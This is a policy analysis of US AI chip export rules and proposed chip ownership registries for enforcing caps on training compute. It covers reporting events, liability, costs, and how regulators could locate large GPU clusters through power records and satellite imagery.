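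The rule also covers changes after the original sale. If a data centre later starts providing more than the threshold to the restricted companies, its owner, its operator or another party making the transfer needs a licence, even if that party had no role in the export. Data centres that already provided this much have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026), this exemption applies only if the computing is exclusively for that purpose and the parties meet reporting requirements.

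To comply, operators will have to record how much computing power each customer can use and who ultimately owns that customer. Sales records do not contain this information, which would be valuable for enforcing a cap because the firm that trains a model often rents its chips. But the threshold applies only to customers tied to particular countries.

These provisions may still change, and BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that an interim final rule lets the Commerce Department skip much of the usual process. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) links the timing to pressure on the Commerce Secretary after reports that the department had ignored smuggling of Nvidia chips to China.

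### What Malaysia cannot see

Malaysia's response shows that little of the sellers' information reaches the country where the chips arrive. *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (The News International, December 1, 2026) reported that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had asked Washington for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. Johari told parliament that officials were struggling to enforce the new controls because they lacked proper records of the customers.

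Malaysia has some records of its own. Since July 2025, it has required companies to get permits to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country, EconoTimes reports. It also has a list of 117 approved data-centre projects, whose owners it planned to notify about the American rule, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

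Officials cannot work out from either record how many chips should be in the country. The permits cover chips that leave, if the exporter applies for one, and the project list covers buildings. Officials have no list of arrivals from which to subtract the permitted exports, so they cannot check whether the remaining chips are still there. In November, the ministry was trying to do this for one company, Speedmatrix, by checking whether chips it had brought into Malaysia had later left lawfully.

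The United States has more of the missing information than Malaysia, and the new licences and exporter reports will add to it. BIS could share the importers' names, but the list would only be a starting point, because importers may have since sold the chips. The rule also puts pressure on governments to cooperate. BIS plans to monitor countries that tolerate evasion, and possible penalties include import restrictions and further licence requirements.

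### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally ended a more ambitious system, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for close allies and trusted companies, and it added controls on the weights of some advanced models.

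Most countries would each have had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, with separate routes for smaller orders and approved data-centre companies. To apply these quotas, BIS would have had to keep a running total of the chips sent to each country under them. This record would not have included chips already in the country or a full list of owners.

BIS never enforced the rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and formally did so in November 2026. Morrison Foerster points out that some parts survive, including the worldwide reach of US controls over chips made abroad with American technology. BIS therefore still has authority over many foreign sales, but no longer has a framework that would require it to total them by country.

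### The Chip Security Act

A bill in Congress would go further in tracking chips after export. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to secure advanced chips with a mechanism for verifying their location. Many readers would take that to mean a device or software on the chip. But a July 2025 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), defined the mechanisms more broadly. It accepted:

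- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic certifications by an American company or its subsidiaries that all the chips are accounted for;
- electronic location checks that measure a chip's replies to a trusted server;
- other methods that the Secretary of Commerce finds can verify location with significant confidence.

The audits and certifications don't depend on any feature of the chip. A certification is weaker than an audit because it comes from the company that controls the hardware, although the draft allowed it only if the company could verifiably show continuous and secure control. An auditor visits the building, but the chips could be moved between visits. Under the draft, the bill also could not be read to require hardware-based location checks, or features that might hinder the chip, such as a remote kill switch.

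Licence holders would have had to report promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user or had been tampered with. A seller that received no such information would not have had to report anything under this duty.

The draft came close to creating a registry in a short passage on enforcement. The Secretary could, but did not have to, keep a record of each covered chip's location and current end user, and could require licence holders to supply the information. Full use of this power would create a kind of continuing record that no export rule provides. But the draft covered only chips sent to or transferred within foreign countries, and the record would name the end user, who may be renting the chip from its owner.

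The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill by voice vote on March 26, 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported. In July, senators planned to include it in a package of amendments to the annual defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. That would give it a better chance of passing than on its own. However, Democrats had just voted against opening debate on the defence bill, and the technology industry opposed the chip measures.

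Even if Congress passed the bill and the Secretary kept the optional record, nobody would have a standing list of every accelerator's owner. The record would omit chips inside the United States and those Huawei sells in China. An American company can buy 41 servers with 328 H100s from an American distributor without either of them telling the government. The distributor will have an invoice naming the company, but nobody has to update it if the company sells the servers a month later.

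## Proposed designs for a chip registry

Under a chip registry, the agency that keeps the record (the registrar) would open an entry for each accelerator at manufacture. The chip's holders would have to update that entry until the chip was scrapped, including when a company resold its servers.

Researchers have published several designs since 2023, with different aims. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for governments to verify each other's compliance with rules on large training runs. The plan includes a directory of who owns each data-centre AI chip, which inspectors would use to pick chips to examine.

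Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed a chip registry to stop smuggling to China in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. BIS would record exported chips and spot-check their identity numbers. They proposed a simpler version in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Companies would notify BIS of large transfers, and BIS would store the reports in a database. They think BIS could do this with its existing budget and powers.

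*Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (Cheng, 2024), a report for the research group Convergence Analysis, proposes another American design. Chip companies would have to register high-end chips when they make them, and later holders would have to report transfers.

Two later papers propose successors to the international ledger that Sastry and colleagues outlined. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a registry that would begin with the United States and its allies. It would be the first phase of a Secure Chips Agreement, which would forbid members to use the best chips for excessively risky training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global system that could halt large training runs and would combine a register of chip production with a record of who holds each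 finished chip. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues likewise requires states to locate existing chips and track new ones.

| Proposal | Scope | Unit | Threshold or exemption | Registrar | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Data-centre AI chips worldwide | Chip | Individuals, if they own a small share | Group of governments | Last holder answers for missing wafers and dies |
| CNAS, 2023 | Controlled chips exported from the US | Chip | Purchases of about 8 chips or fewer | BIS | Investigation, temporary ban on exports to the owner |
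| Sastry and colleagues | New chips for AI supercomputers | Chip | Small consumers, if possible | International, form left open | Liability for diversion |
| Convergence Analysis, 2024 | High-end chips, with transfers tracked worldwide | Chip | High-end chips only | BIS | Exclusion from American supply chains |
| CNAS, 2025 | Transfers with a foreign party or place | "Item" in an export category | Transfers of 100 items or fewer | BIS | Fines, trade blacklist |
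| Al Ramiah and colleagues | High-performance chips worldwide | Chip | Chips below a set performance | New international body | Fines, seizure, loss of supplies |
| Scher and colleagues | Existing and new AI chips | H100 equivalent | Groups of up to 16 | Coalition of states | Export controls, sanctions, visa bans |

### From manufacture to scrap

None of these designs has detailed rules for every event in a chip's life. In the table below, the entries for manufacture and sale come mainly from the published proposals, and those for repair and scrapping are inferred from what a working rule would need. Where a second party could report the same event, the table adds that party so the two reports can be compared.

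| Event | Who reports | What they report | What the registrar checks it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip factory, packaging firm | Batch, working chips, scrap, identity numbers | Machine logs, purchases of materials |
| First sale | Seller and buyer | Identity numbers, buyer, delivery address | Factory totals, customs and shipping papers |
| Resale | Seller and new owner | Identity numbers, new owner, date, address | The previous entry, the other party's report |
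| Relocation | Owner and data centre operator | Old and new site | Shipping papers, site visits |
| Repair | Owner and workshop | Numbers of the failed and replacement modules | Warranty claims, the workshop's stock |
| Scrapping or loss | Owner and recycler | Identity numbers, cause, proof of destruction | The recycler's records, usual failure rates |

Counting new chips may be the easiest step. According to Shavit, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide in 2023 could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, the kind used for efficient training. Governments could film the key machines continuously and track sales of lithography equipment to learn of new plants. The firms that cut up the wafers and package the dies are more widely spread, so each handover needs its own record. Even small diversions matter. If 80 percent of the dies work, seven wafers yield about 336 H100s, enough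 to exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days.

The registry links the chip's number to an owner at the first sale. Fist and Grunewald propose collecting this information through export licences that BIS would normally grant, much as an existing rule requires exporters of certain high-performance computers to report after shipment. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that inspectors compare the entries with factory logs, customs documents and the purchasing records of large cloud companies.

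Only the 2025 CNAS proposal sets a firm deadline for reporting a transfer, giving whoever initiates the transaction one month. That is quick for tracing smugglers but slow for enforcing a strict cap. About 975 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in 30 days at a utilisation of 0.4, so a buyer could finish a prohibited run before the sale had to be reported. To catch sales of that size in time, a registrar would need a report before delivery or within days of it.

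The same proposal covers moves as well as sales, but only if a foreign party or place is involved. A cap that applied everywhere would also require owners to report moves within a country, since inspectors need to know which building to visit.

A registry would need regular updates as chips were repaired or replaced. Fist and Grunewald estimate that about 5 percent of data-centre accelerators fail each year. They based this on the rated reliability of Nvidia's A100, adjusted for how much faster than its rating an earlier chip had failed in a supercomputer. At that rate, a registry of a million chips would have to record 50,000 failures a year, or nearly 1,000 a week. If owners reported only the number of chips on site, the totals would stay correct but the registered identity numbers would become outdated.

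An owner could hide working chips by reporting them as scrapped. If an owner of 100,000 accelerators had a true annual failure rate of 5 percent but reported 5.4 percent, 400 working chips would be missing from the registry after a year. Shavit proposes investigating any owner who loses a large number of chips or destroys them beyond recognition, and expects such cases to be rare. Under a 10^24 cap, a few hundred chips would already be a large number, and the registrar would have to add up small losses over several years.

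Chips sold before the registry opens need a different kind of entry. Shavit warned in 2023 that hundreds of thousands were already in use and that governments might be unable to locate some of them. Scher and Thiergart suggest that owners declare their chips and that inspectors visit to count them. A registrar could compare those declarations with old sales records, but the records would often identify only a distributor.

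### What is left without devices on the chip

Shavit's plan depends most on the chip itself. Firmware would occasionally save part of the model in the chip's memory, and the owner would keep a full record of each training run. Inspectors would check that the saved fragments matched the record, partly by repeating some of the training. Without the firmware, the directory would still tell inspectors which chips an owner should have. They could confirm that a chip was there but could not learn from the chip what it had computed.

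Al Ramiah and colleagues propose combining hardware limits, tracking and legal rules, and expect the system to fail if any one is missing. Part of their tracking also assumes that chips report their own use, since they want an automatic alert when a chip registered to one laboratory shows activity in another region. If the chips cannot report, the registrar has to rely on audits, customs inspections and the threat of cutting off supplies.

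The American designs rely less on features built into the chip. Convergence Analysis left such features out because it judged them difficult to implement and probably possible to bypass. Fist and Grunewald's first registry needs only a readable identity number. Their 2025 paper also recommends software that checks a chip's location, because smugglers can easily fool manual inspections and can later combine small orders into a large cluster. They designed the notification rule to be useful even without that software.

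Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, monitoring would start by checking whether chips are training new models or running existing ones. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check some of this from records. A data centre would log its chips' work and show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a prohibited training run. Inspectors would test the log by repeating some of the declared work on computers that both sides trusted. Scher and Thiergart credit Baker and colleagues with progress on how to show that the unexplained hours are too few.

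For a big data centre, the log would have to be nearly complete. A training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours, which a site with 100,000 H100s can supply in seven hours. That is only about 0.3 percent of the site's capacity over 90 days.

A registry that opened soon could not rely on chips that measure their own use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that such metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely.

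### Chips, servers and identity numbers

Registering whole servers would suit sellers, who already invoice them that way, but it can exempt far more chips than the reporting threshold suggests. The 2025 proposal from CNAS applies to transfers of more than 100 items in export category 4A090, which includes computers and circuit boards that contain controlled chips. If an eight-chip server counts as one item, a company could sell 100 servers, containing 800 H100s in total, without reporting the sale. If each item is a rack of 72 newer chips, an exempt sale could contain 7,200 chips.

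A registry that counts chips avoids this problem but needs more entries. The server maker could reduce the work by filing a list of each server's chip numbers once, under the server's own number. Later owners could then report the sale of a complete server with that one number, and would have to list individual chips only after a repair or if they broke the server up for parts.

A chip's identifying number has to stay with the hardware. Anyone can peel off a label, and a skilled technician may be able to change a number in rewritable memory. A number burned permanently into the silicon is harder to alter, and Shavit lists this among the main security requirements. Even then, an inspector who reads the number through software has to trust that the software reports it correctly.

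How to add an identifier cheaply without harming the chip is an open question, according to Sastry and colleagues. One idea they mention is a physically unclonable function, a circuit that turns tiny random manufacturing differences into a fingerprint for each chip. A forger could copy a printed number onto another chip but could not easily reproduce those differences. Such a circuit is compatible with a records-only registry because it identifies a chip when somebody tests it and does not report the chip's location or activity.

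### National or international registrar

The United States could start a registry fairly quickly. Convergence Analysis noted in 2024 that Nvidia and AMD had over 95 percent of the market for high-end AI chips, so the government could register nearly all new chips on sale by working with two or three companies. That is less true now that Google sells some of its TPUs. The group thought a president could order the Bureau of Industry and Security to create the registry but would need Congress to pay for it.

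Tracking chips abroad would be harder. The US government can require an American company to report a sale, but Convergence Analysis found no precedent for requiring a foreign company to report a sale to another foreign company. It suggested expanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule, through which the United States controls some goods made abroad with American technology, and cutting off companies that refused to report. It expected allies to object to this as American overreach and surveillance.

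The choice of registrar also depends on who might break the cap. A national agency can enforce a domestic law against companies, but Scher and Thiergart assume that the most capable violators of an international agreement would be states. A national agency cannot reassure a rival government that its own country is complying. China, for example, would have no reason to believe the American entries in a registry run by BIS alone.

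Shavit would therefore give the job to a group of governments acting on behalf of the rest, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites for its members. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a new technical body, which might have no power over governments. It would set standards, keep the registry and issue warnings, leaving national regulators to seize chips or fine companies. A government that had organised the violation could ignore the warning, so other states would have to respond with trade measures.

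Belfield's plan to start with allies is a compromise that includes the countries dominating the supply chain without waiting for a worldwide treaty. The allies could verify each other's entries, but chips that left the group would drop out of the record unless the exporter or the new owner kept reporting.

### Small owners and liability for missing chips

Most of the designs exempt small owners. Fist and Grunewald suggest exempting purchases of about eight chips or fewer. Eight H100s would take ten years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so one such purchase is no threat, but 41 of these purchases would give a buyer enough chips to break the cap in 90 days. An exemption based on an owner's total holdings would prevent this, although the registrar would still need to know about small purchases to apply it.

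One solution is for sellers to report every sale, while owners with few chips have no further duties. The registrar could then add up each buyer's purchases and notice when the total crossed the threshold. This would put more private buyers into the database, and it would fail if a buyer used several names.

Both Shavit and the 2023 CNAS paper would exempt small owners only if such owners hold a small part of the market. That condition is too loose for a low cap, because one percent of a market of a million chips is 10,000 chips, about 30 times the number of H100s needed to reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days.

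Liability rules affect whether owners keep their entries up to date. Fist and Grunewald explain that under US export law, a seller commits a crime only by breaking the rules wilfully, and that civil penalties depend partly on negligence and concealment. This gives companies a reason to do the minimum required checks and otherwise learn as little as possible about where their chips go.

Shavit would make the most recent holder responsible for any wafer or die that went missing before sale. If the same rule applied to finished chips, a seller would remain liable until the registrar accepted the transfer, so the seller would want to report the transfer quickly and identify the buyer correctly. The buyer would want to count the chips on arrival, before taking responsibility for them.

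A fine has to be large compared with the value of a chip. Fist and Grunewald calculate that civil penalties for 2,100 smuggled H100s a year would pay for a $122 million increase in BIS's budget. That is about $58,000 per chip, nearly twice the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. Such a fine would deter an established cloud company but not a shell company with no money.

Strict liability could also lead honest owners to hide losses. A company that found 20 chips missing might say nothing and hope that inspectors did not ask to see them. A much smaller penalty for owners who report losses promptly would reduce that temptation, but it would also help owners who secretly sold their chips and reported them stolen. Fist and Grunewald would let BIS investigate previous owners as well as the current one when a chip fails an inspection.

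### Secrecy, privacy and cost

Cloud companies publish little about where their data centres are or how much computing power they have. A full registry would gather that information in one place. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator with detailed data on companies' compute would attract spies, and that officials who left to work for a company's competitor could take valuable knowledge with them. They recommend collecting only what is necessary, sending it over secure channels and limiting who can see it.

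An ownership registry requires less information than reports on training. It has to contain each chip's identification number, owner and location, but nothing about the models trained on the chips or their data. Even so, rival companies and foreign armed forces would want a list of every large cluster. Governments could keep the details in national databases and share only totals, but other countries would then have a harder time checking for false entries.

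A registry should place little burden on private individuals. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, and few people own one. Governments already collect comparable information. The US, for example, requires businesses to report cash payments above $10,000. Sastry and colleagues are more concerned that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse a registry, and that the range of chips that need registering might have to grow. If developers learned to train large models on many linked gaming cards, a regulator would have to choose between registering consumers' hardware and leaving a gap in the registry.

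Sellers would bear part of the burden. Fist and Grunewald expect it to be minor, because large sellers probably track the relevant information already and could automate their reports, while small distributors make few enough sales to report by hand. This is plausible for new servers, but second-hand dealers and repair workshops, which handle mixed lots of individual modules, would probably have more work per chip.

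In a 2023 CNAS paper, Fist and Grunewald estimate that a pilot would cost the registrar under $1 million. A full programme able to inspect 30,000 chips a year would cost about $11 million annually, roughly the price of 350 H100s, and most of that would pay for 33 staff. Owners would post selected chips to a government office, which would return them within a day or two of their arrival. Fist and Grunewald expect ordinary failures to make data centres replace 10 to 100 times as many chips as they send for inspection. The cost estimates cover only exported chips, so a registry that also covered chips inside the United States and processed every repair would cost more.

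### Buyers and states outside the registry

Some buyers might avoid registration by going to other suppliers. Sastry and colleagues call this regulatory flight and expect customers to favour the cloud companies least able to monitor them. Convergence Analysis is less worried, because registration alone does not stop anyone from buying or using chips. This is a good reason to expect little flight among companies that only dislike the paperwork, but if the registry enforces a cap, a developer who intends to break it has a strong reason to find an unregistered supplier.

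A developer trying to exceed the cap could look for chips that were never registered. Sastry and colleagues doubt that a chip factory would secretly make more than it declared, but suggest detecting this with measuring devices on its machines and checks on its purchases of materials. They see a more serious risk in black-market chips in smaller countries, where malicious buyers could exploit weak regulation. These would mostly be ordinary chips diverted after manufacture, so the registry would contain their identification numbers and last declared owners. Customs officers would have trouble finding them because chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation.

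Governments may also refuse to join. Al Ramiah and colleagues would pressure them by withholding lithography machines, design software and technical support, and Scher and colleagues' draft includes export controls on chips and chipmaking supplies. This pressure could be strong because, as Sastry and colleagues point out, some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods that nuclear suppliers jointly control. They also warn that denying chips to a country encourages it to build its own supply chain.

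Scher and Thiergart argue that concentrating AI chips in fewer countries would reduce the number of governments that must participate. China would still be one of them. By the higher estimate, Huawei made more than 700 times as many 910C chips in 2025 as are needed to exceed a 10^24 FLOP cap in 90 days.

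## From an ownership entry to a located cluster

Even a complete and accurate registry would only list chips, owners and addresses. To enforce a cap with it, a regulator would have to add up the entries, identify the totals large enough to breach the cap, and match each one to a building that inspectors can visit. The regulator would then have to find out who uses the chips, which an ownership record does not show.

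### Totals by owner and by site

The regulator would first add up the chips belonging to each beneficial owner, the person or company that really controls them, because large companies often hold property through subsidiaries. If three subsidiaries had 110 H100s each, their parent would have the 325 needed to reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, even though no single subsidiary would.

Ownership can be hard to assign even when nobody is hiding it. Technology companies sometimes share ownership of AI data centres with developers or outside investors, through a joint venture or a company set up for that one project. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership gives some of xAI's data centres and Meta's planned Hyperion site as examples. Epoch AI credits such chips to the technology company without applying a strict legal test, but a regulator would need a written rule. The rule could count a joint venture's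 chips towards the total of every partner able to direct their use, but only once in the national total.

The regulator would also add up the chips at each site, so it has to define a site. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, considered four definitions: one building, one campus, all chips within a fixed distance, and any system able to train a large model, however spread out. They chose the campus because public reports seldom give exact locations and almost never describe the network between buildings. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* uses a looser definition, which covers nearby buildings, usually less than 10 kilometres apart, with the same hardware owner or operator. A regulator could demand the network details that researchers lack, so it could use the fourth definition, which depends on whether the chips can train a large model together.

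Both totals are necessary. An owner's chips may be spread across several cities, and one site may hold chips belonging to unrelated companies, since many data centres rent space to firms that bring their own servers.

The regulator would then list every total above the number of chips needed to breach the cap. For a cap of 10^24 FLOP, that number is about 80 H100s, assuming a violator could train for a year.

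### An invented example

Suppose a registry contains the following entries for fictional companies.

| Registered owner | Parent | Address | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Cloud | Alder Group | 1 Mill Lane | 1,920 |
| Alder Leasing | Alder Group | 2 Mill Lane | 1,280 |
| Alder Health | Alder Group | Hospital in another city | 64 |
| Birch Bank | None | 1 Mill Lane | 240 |

Alder Group has 3,264 H100s, of which 3,200 are at Mill Lane and 64 are at the hospital. Birch Bank rents space at Mill Lane for another 240, which brings the site's total to 3,440. Alder and Birch are both above the limit of 80 chips. The hospital's chips would be below the limit on their own, but they still count toward Alder's total.

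The regulator next works out how much electricity the Mill Lane chips should need, using formulas from Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of data centres. An H100 server with eight chips draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI multiplies server power by 1.14 to allow for other computing equipment, and then by 1.4 for cooling and other building loads, or by 1.2 if the owner is one of the largest cloud companies. For Mill Lane's 3,440 chips, the total is 3,440 × 1.275 × 1.14 × 1.4, or about 7,000 kilowatts (7 megawatts).

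The electricity supplier's contract shows a 10-megawatt connection serving both buildings, and their metered demand peaked at 6.8 megawatts over the past year. The planning file describes two computer halls. The operator's air-quality permit for its diesel generators lists four, at 2.5 megawatts each. A satellite picture shows the generators, a small substation and rows of rooftop cooling units. This evidence fits the registry entries, so the regulator can be fairly sure it has the right buildings.

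A mismatch would not necessarily mean anyone had lied. If the meter had peaked at 3 megawatts, half the servers might still have been in boxes, because installation can take weeks or months after delivery. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million H100 equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025 if chips took one quarter to install, but only 12 million if they took two. A registry would be easier to match to power records if owners also reported the date they switched the chips on.

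Inspectors then visit Mill Lane, count 430 servers and compare the chips' identity numbers with the registry. The regulator now knows where the cluster is and that Alder's 3,200 chips there could perform 10^24 FLOP in about nine days. The entries and the server count don't show whether the chips have ever done so.

### Lawful owners above the limit

In a real registry, most companies at the top of such a list would be there lawfully. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI compute. Each could break a 10^24 FLOP cap with a tiny part of its hardware, and so could any large AI laboratory. OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If all of those chips could work on one training run, they would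 reach 10^24 FLOP in about 24 minutes and 10^26 in 40 hours.

Owning enough chips to break the cap is therefore no evidence of a breach. The regulator can use the list to decide whom to ask about training and which sites to inspect first. It can also set aside owners with too few chips to break the cap in a reasonable time, unless they are working with someone else.

The list would also leave out some of the most important developers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI, which estimates Anthropic's compute at about 1.19 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Most of these chips would be registered to cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. SpaceX, which trains its own models, also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, so a chip registered to SpaceX may be training a competitor's model.

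Some chips pass through two rentals. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents compute from smaller cloud companies and then rents it to its own customers. The smaller company's records would list Microsoft as the customer, so the regulator would have to ask Microsoft who was using the chips.

A company's chip total is a poor guide to how much compute a developer can use, even when the developer is part of that company. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), much of Google's compute is unavailable to its laboratory Google DeepMind because Google rents it out or needs it for other work. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents. The range is wide largely because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips.

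AI developers use only part of their compute to train new models. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for research and development and the other half to run its products. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

### Training reports and customer records

To learn how owners and renters use their chips, a regulator would need at least two more kinds of record: developers' reports of each large training run and cloud companies' reports of who rents their chips. Sastry and colleagues treat compulsory reporting of training compute by developers and cloud companies as a separate policy from a chip registry.

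A useful training report would list the developer's name, the model, the dates, the sites, the number and type of chips, and the total FLOP. A customer record would list the renter and its ultimate owner, the number of chips, and the rental period. The regulator could then use the formula for training compute to check whether a reported run is consistent with the chips and time available.

In the invented example, Alder Cloud's customer records show that a company called Cedar Software rented 1,600 H100s for 60 days. Cedar owns no chips, so the registry has no entry for it. At a utilisation of 0.4, its rented chips could have performed 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the cap. Cedar reports that it trained one model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP and spent the rest of the time running finished models for its customers.

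The declared training would have used about 18 percent of what Cedar rented. Cedar's account is possible, but the rental record would also fit a run that passed the cap after 18 days. To tell which happened, inspectors would need logs of what the chips did and a way to check those logs. Without the registry and customer records, though, the regulator would not have known to ask Cedar for its logs.

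A developer may rent from several cloud companies, so the regulator would have to add up its rentals across them, as it does its purchases. That requires records on individual customers. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield suggests that countries in a chip registry could also share limited, aggregated information about data centres and cloud computing jobs. Such totals would reveal less about private business, but a national figure for rented chip-hours would not show Cedar's share.

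Customer records would not help with a company that trains models on its own chips, such as Google or Meta. The regulator would depend on the company's training reports and on inspections of its data centres.

### How well researchers can locate large clusters

Outside researchers have tried to find AI clusters without registry data, and their results give some idea of how much public information could add to a registry. Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 large AI systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They ran automated web searches, went through existing lists of supercomputers, and then looked by hand for each system's chips, owner and location.

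They estimate that their data cover between 10 and 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity as of early 2025. Coverage was 43 percent for Meta, 20 percent for Microsoft, 10 percent for Amazon's cloud division, zero for Apple and under 4 percent for Google's TPUs, which Google seldom discusses in public. Companies had little reason to announce their smaller clusters, and Chinese owners may have wanted to avoid the attention of US regulators.

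Pilz and colleagues also tried to match clusters to known models. They found a likely cluster for about half of the largest training runs, but official confirmation of the match for only a third. A regulator using only public sources to trace a suspicious model to its training cluster would often have failed.

Coverage has since improved. Epoch AI's database of data centres launched with 13 large American sites, which held about 15 percent of the world's AI compute, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide partly because the world total is itself an estimate.

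Epoch AI's researchers find most sites through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, then look for the buildings in satellite images. For example, when they read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the area and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Large cooling units, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

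To estimate the number of chips, the researchers count the cooling units and their fans, work out how much heat the equipment can remove, and convert that into electrical power. They divide the result by the power needed per chip. If they do not know which chips are inside, they infer the type from what the owner was buying at the time. They check their estimates against permits and company statements. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and the researchers settled on 147.

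These power estimates can be badly wrong if the researchers misidentify the equipment. They once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for a building of its size, because they mistook one type of cooling unit for another. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time.

At a large site, an error of that size covers many chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a campus in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 123,000 H100 equivalents. A factor of 1.4 either way gives a range from 88,000 to 172,000, so a satellite estimate could not show that 325 chips were missing from the site.

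Finding a building is not enough to identify the owner of its chips. Epoch AI lists ByteDance as both owner and user of the same campus but marks both as speculative. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* is more definite about another site in the region, naming Huawei as the owner and estimating 81,000 H100 equivalents.

A private firm may have more information than the public databases contain. SemiAnalysis, a research company, sells a model of the data-centre industry that relies partly on satellite pictures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A regulator could buy such data, and could also obtain electricity records that neither the firm nor the compilers of the public databases can see.

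So far, researchers have traced more chips to companies than to buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite Epoch AI data that identified the owning company for 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips, or 78 percent. At that time, the sites in Epoch AI's public database held only about 15 percent of the chips. A registry that required an address for every chip would therefore supply the information that outsiders most often lack.

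### Easy and difficult sites

The largest clusters are the easiest to find. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and Scher and colleagues point out that its power lines are visible even in public satellite pictures. They doubt that any large data centre now gets its power through buried transmission lines.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres only above around 10 megawatts. Part of their evidence is a classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all the smaller ones. Only four smaller sites were tested, however, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

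They attribute the limit to smaller sites needing less distinctive cooling. A site with 10,000 H100 equivalents needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machines, which are unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of equipment as a hospital or hotel. A hundred would fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. Unlike most offices and shops, data centres use power steadily day and night, but so do telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, against 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could visit every data centre above 10 megawatts, but probably not all the smaller ones.

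The table applies the power calculation from the Mill Lane example to clusters that could break a cap in 90 days.

| Cap | H100s needed | Power, with cooling | Chance of finding the site from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 325 | 0.7 MW | Low; resembles an ordinary commercial building |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 | 6.6 MW | Uncertain; below the 10 MW limit |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | 66 MW | High, unless the owner hides it |

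Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s, which leaves little power for cooling and other equipment. With the overheads in the Mill Lane example, 10 megawatts would support about 4,900 H100s. Even with this lower count, a cluster able to break a 10^24 cap is far below the 10-megawatt limit.

These clusters will also become harder to see. Scher and Thiergart cite a trend of computing per watt improving about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued for three years, a cluster able to break a 10^26 cap would need about 16 megawatts instead of 66.

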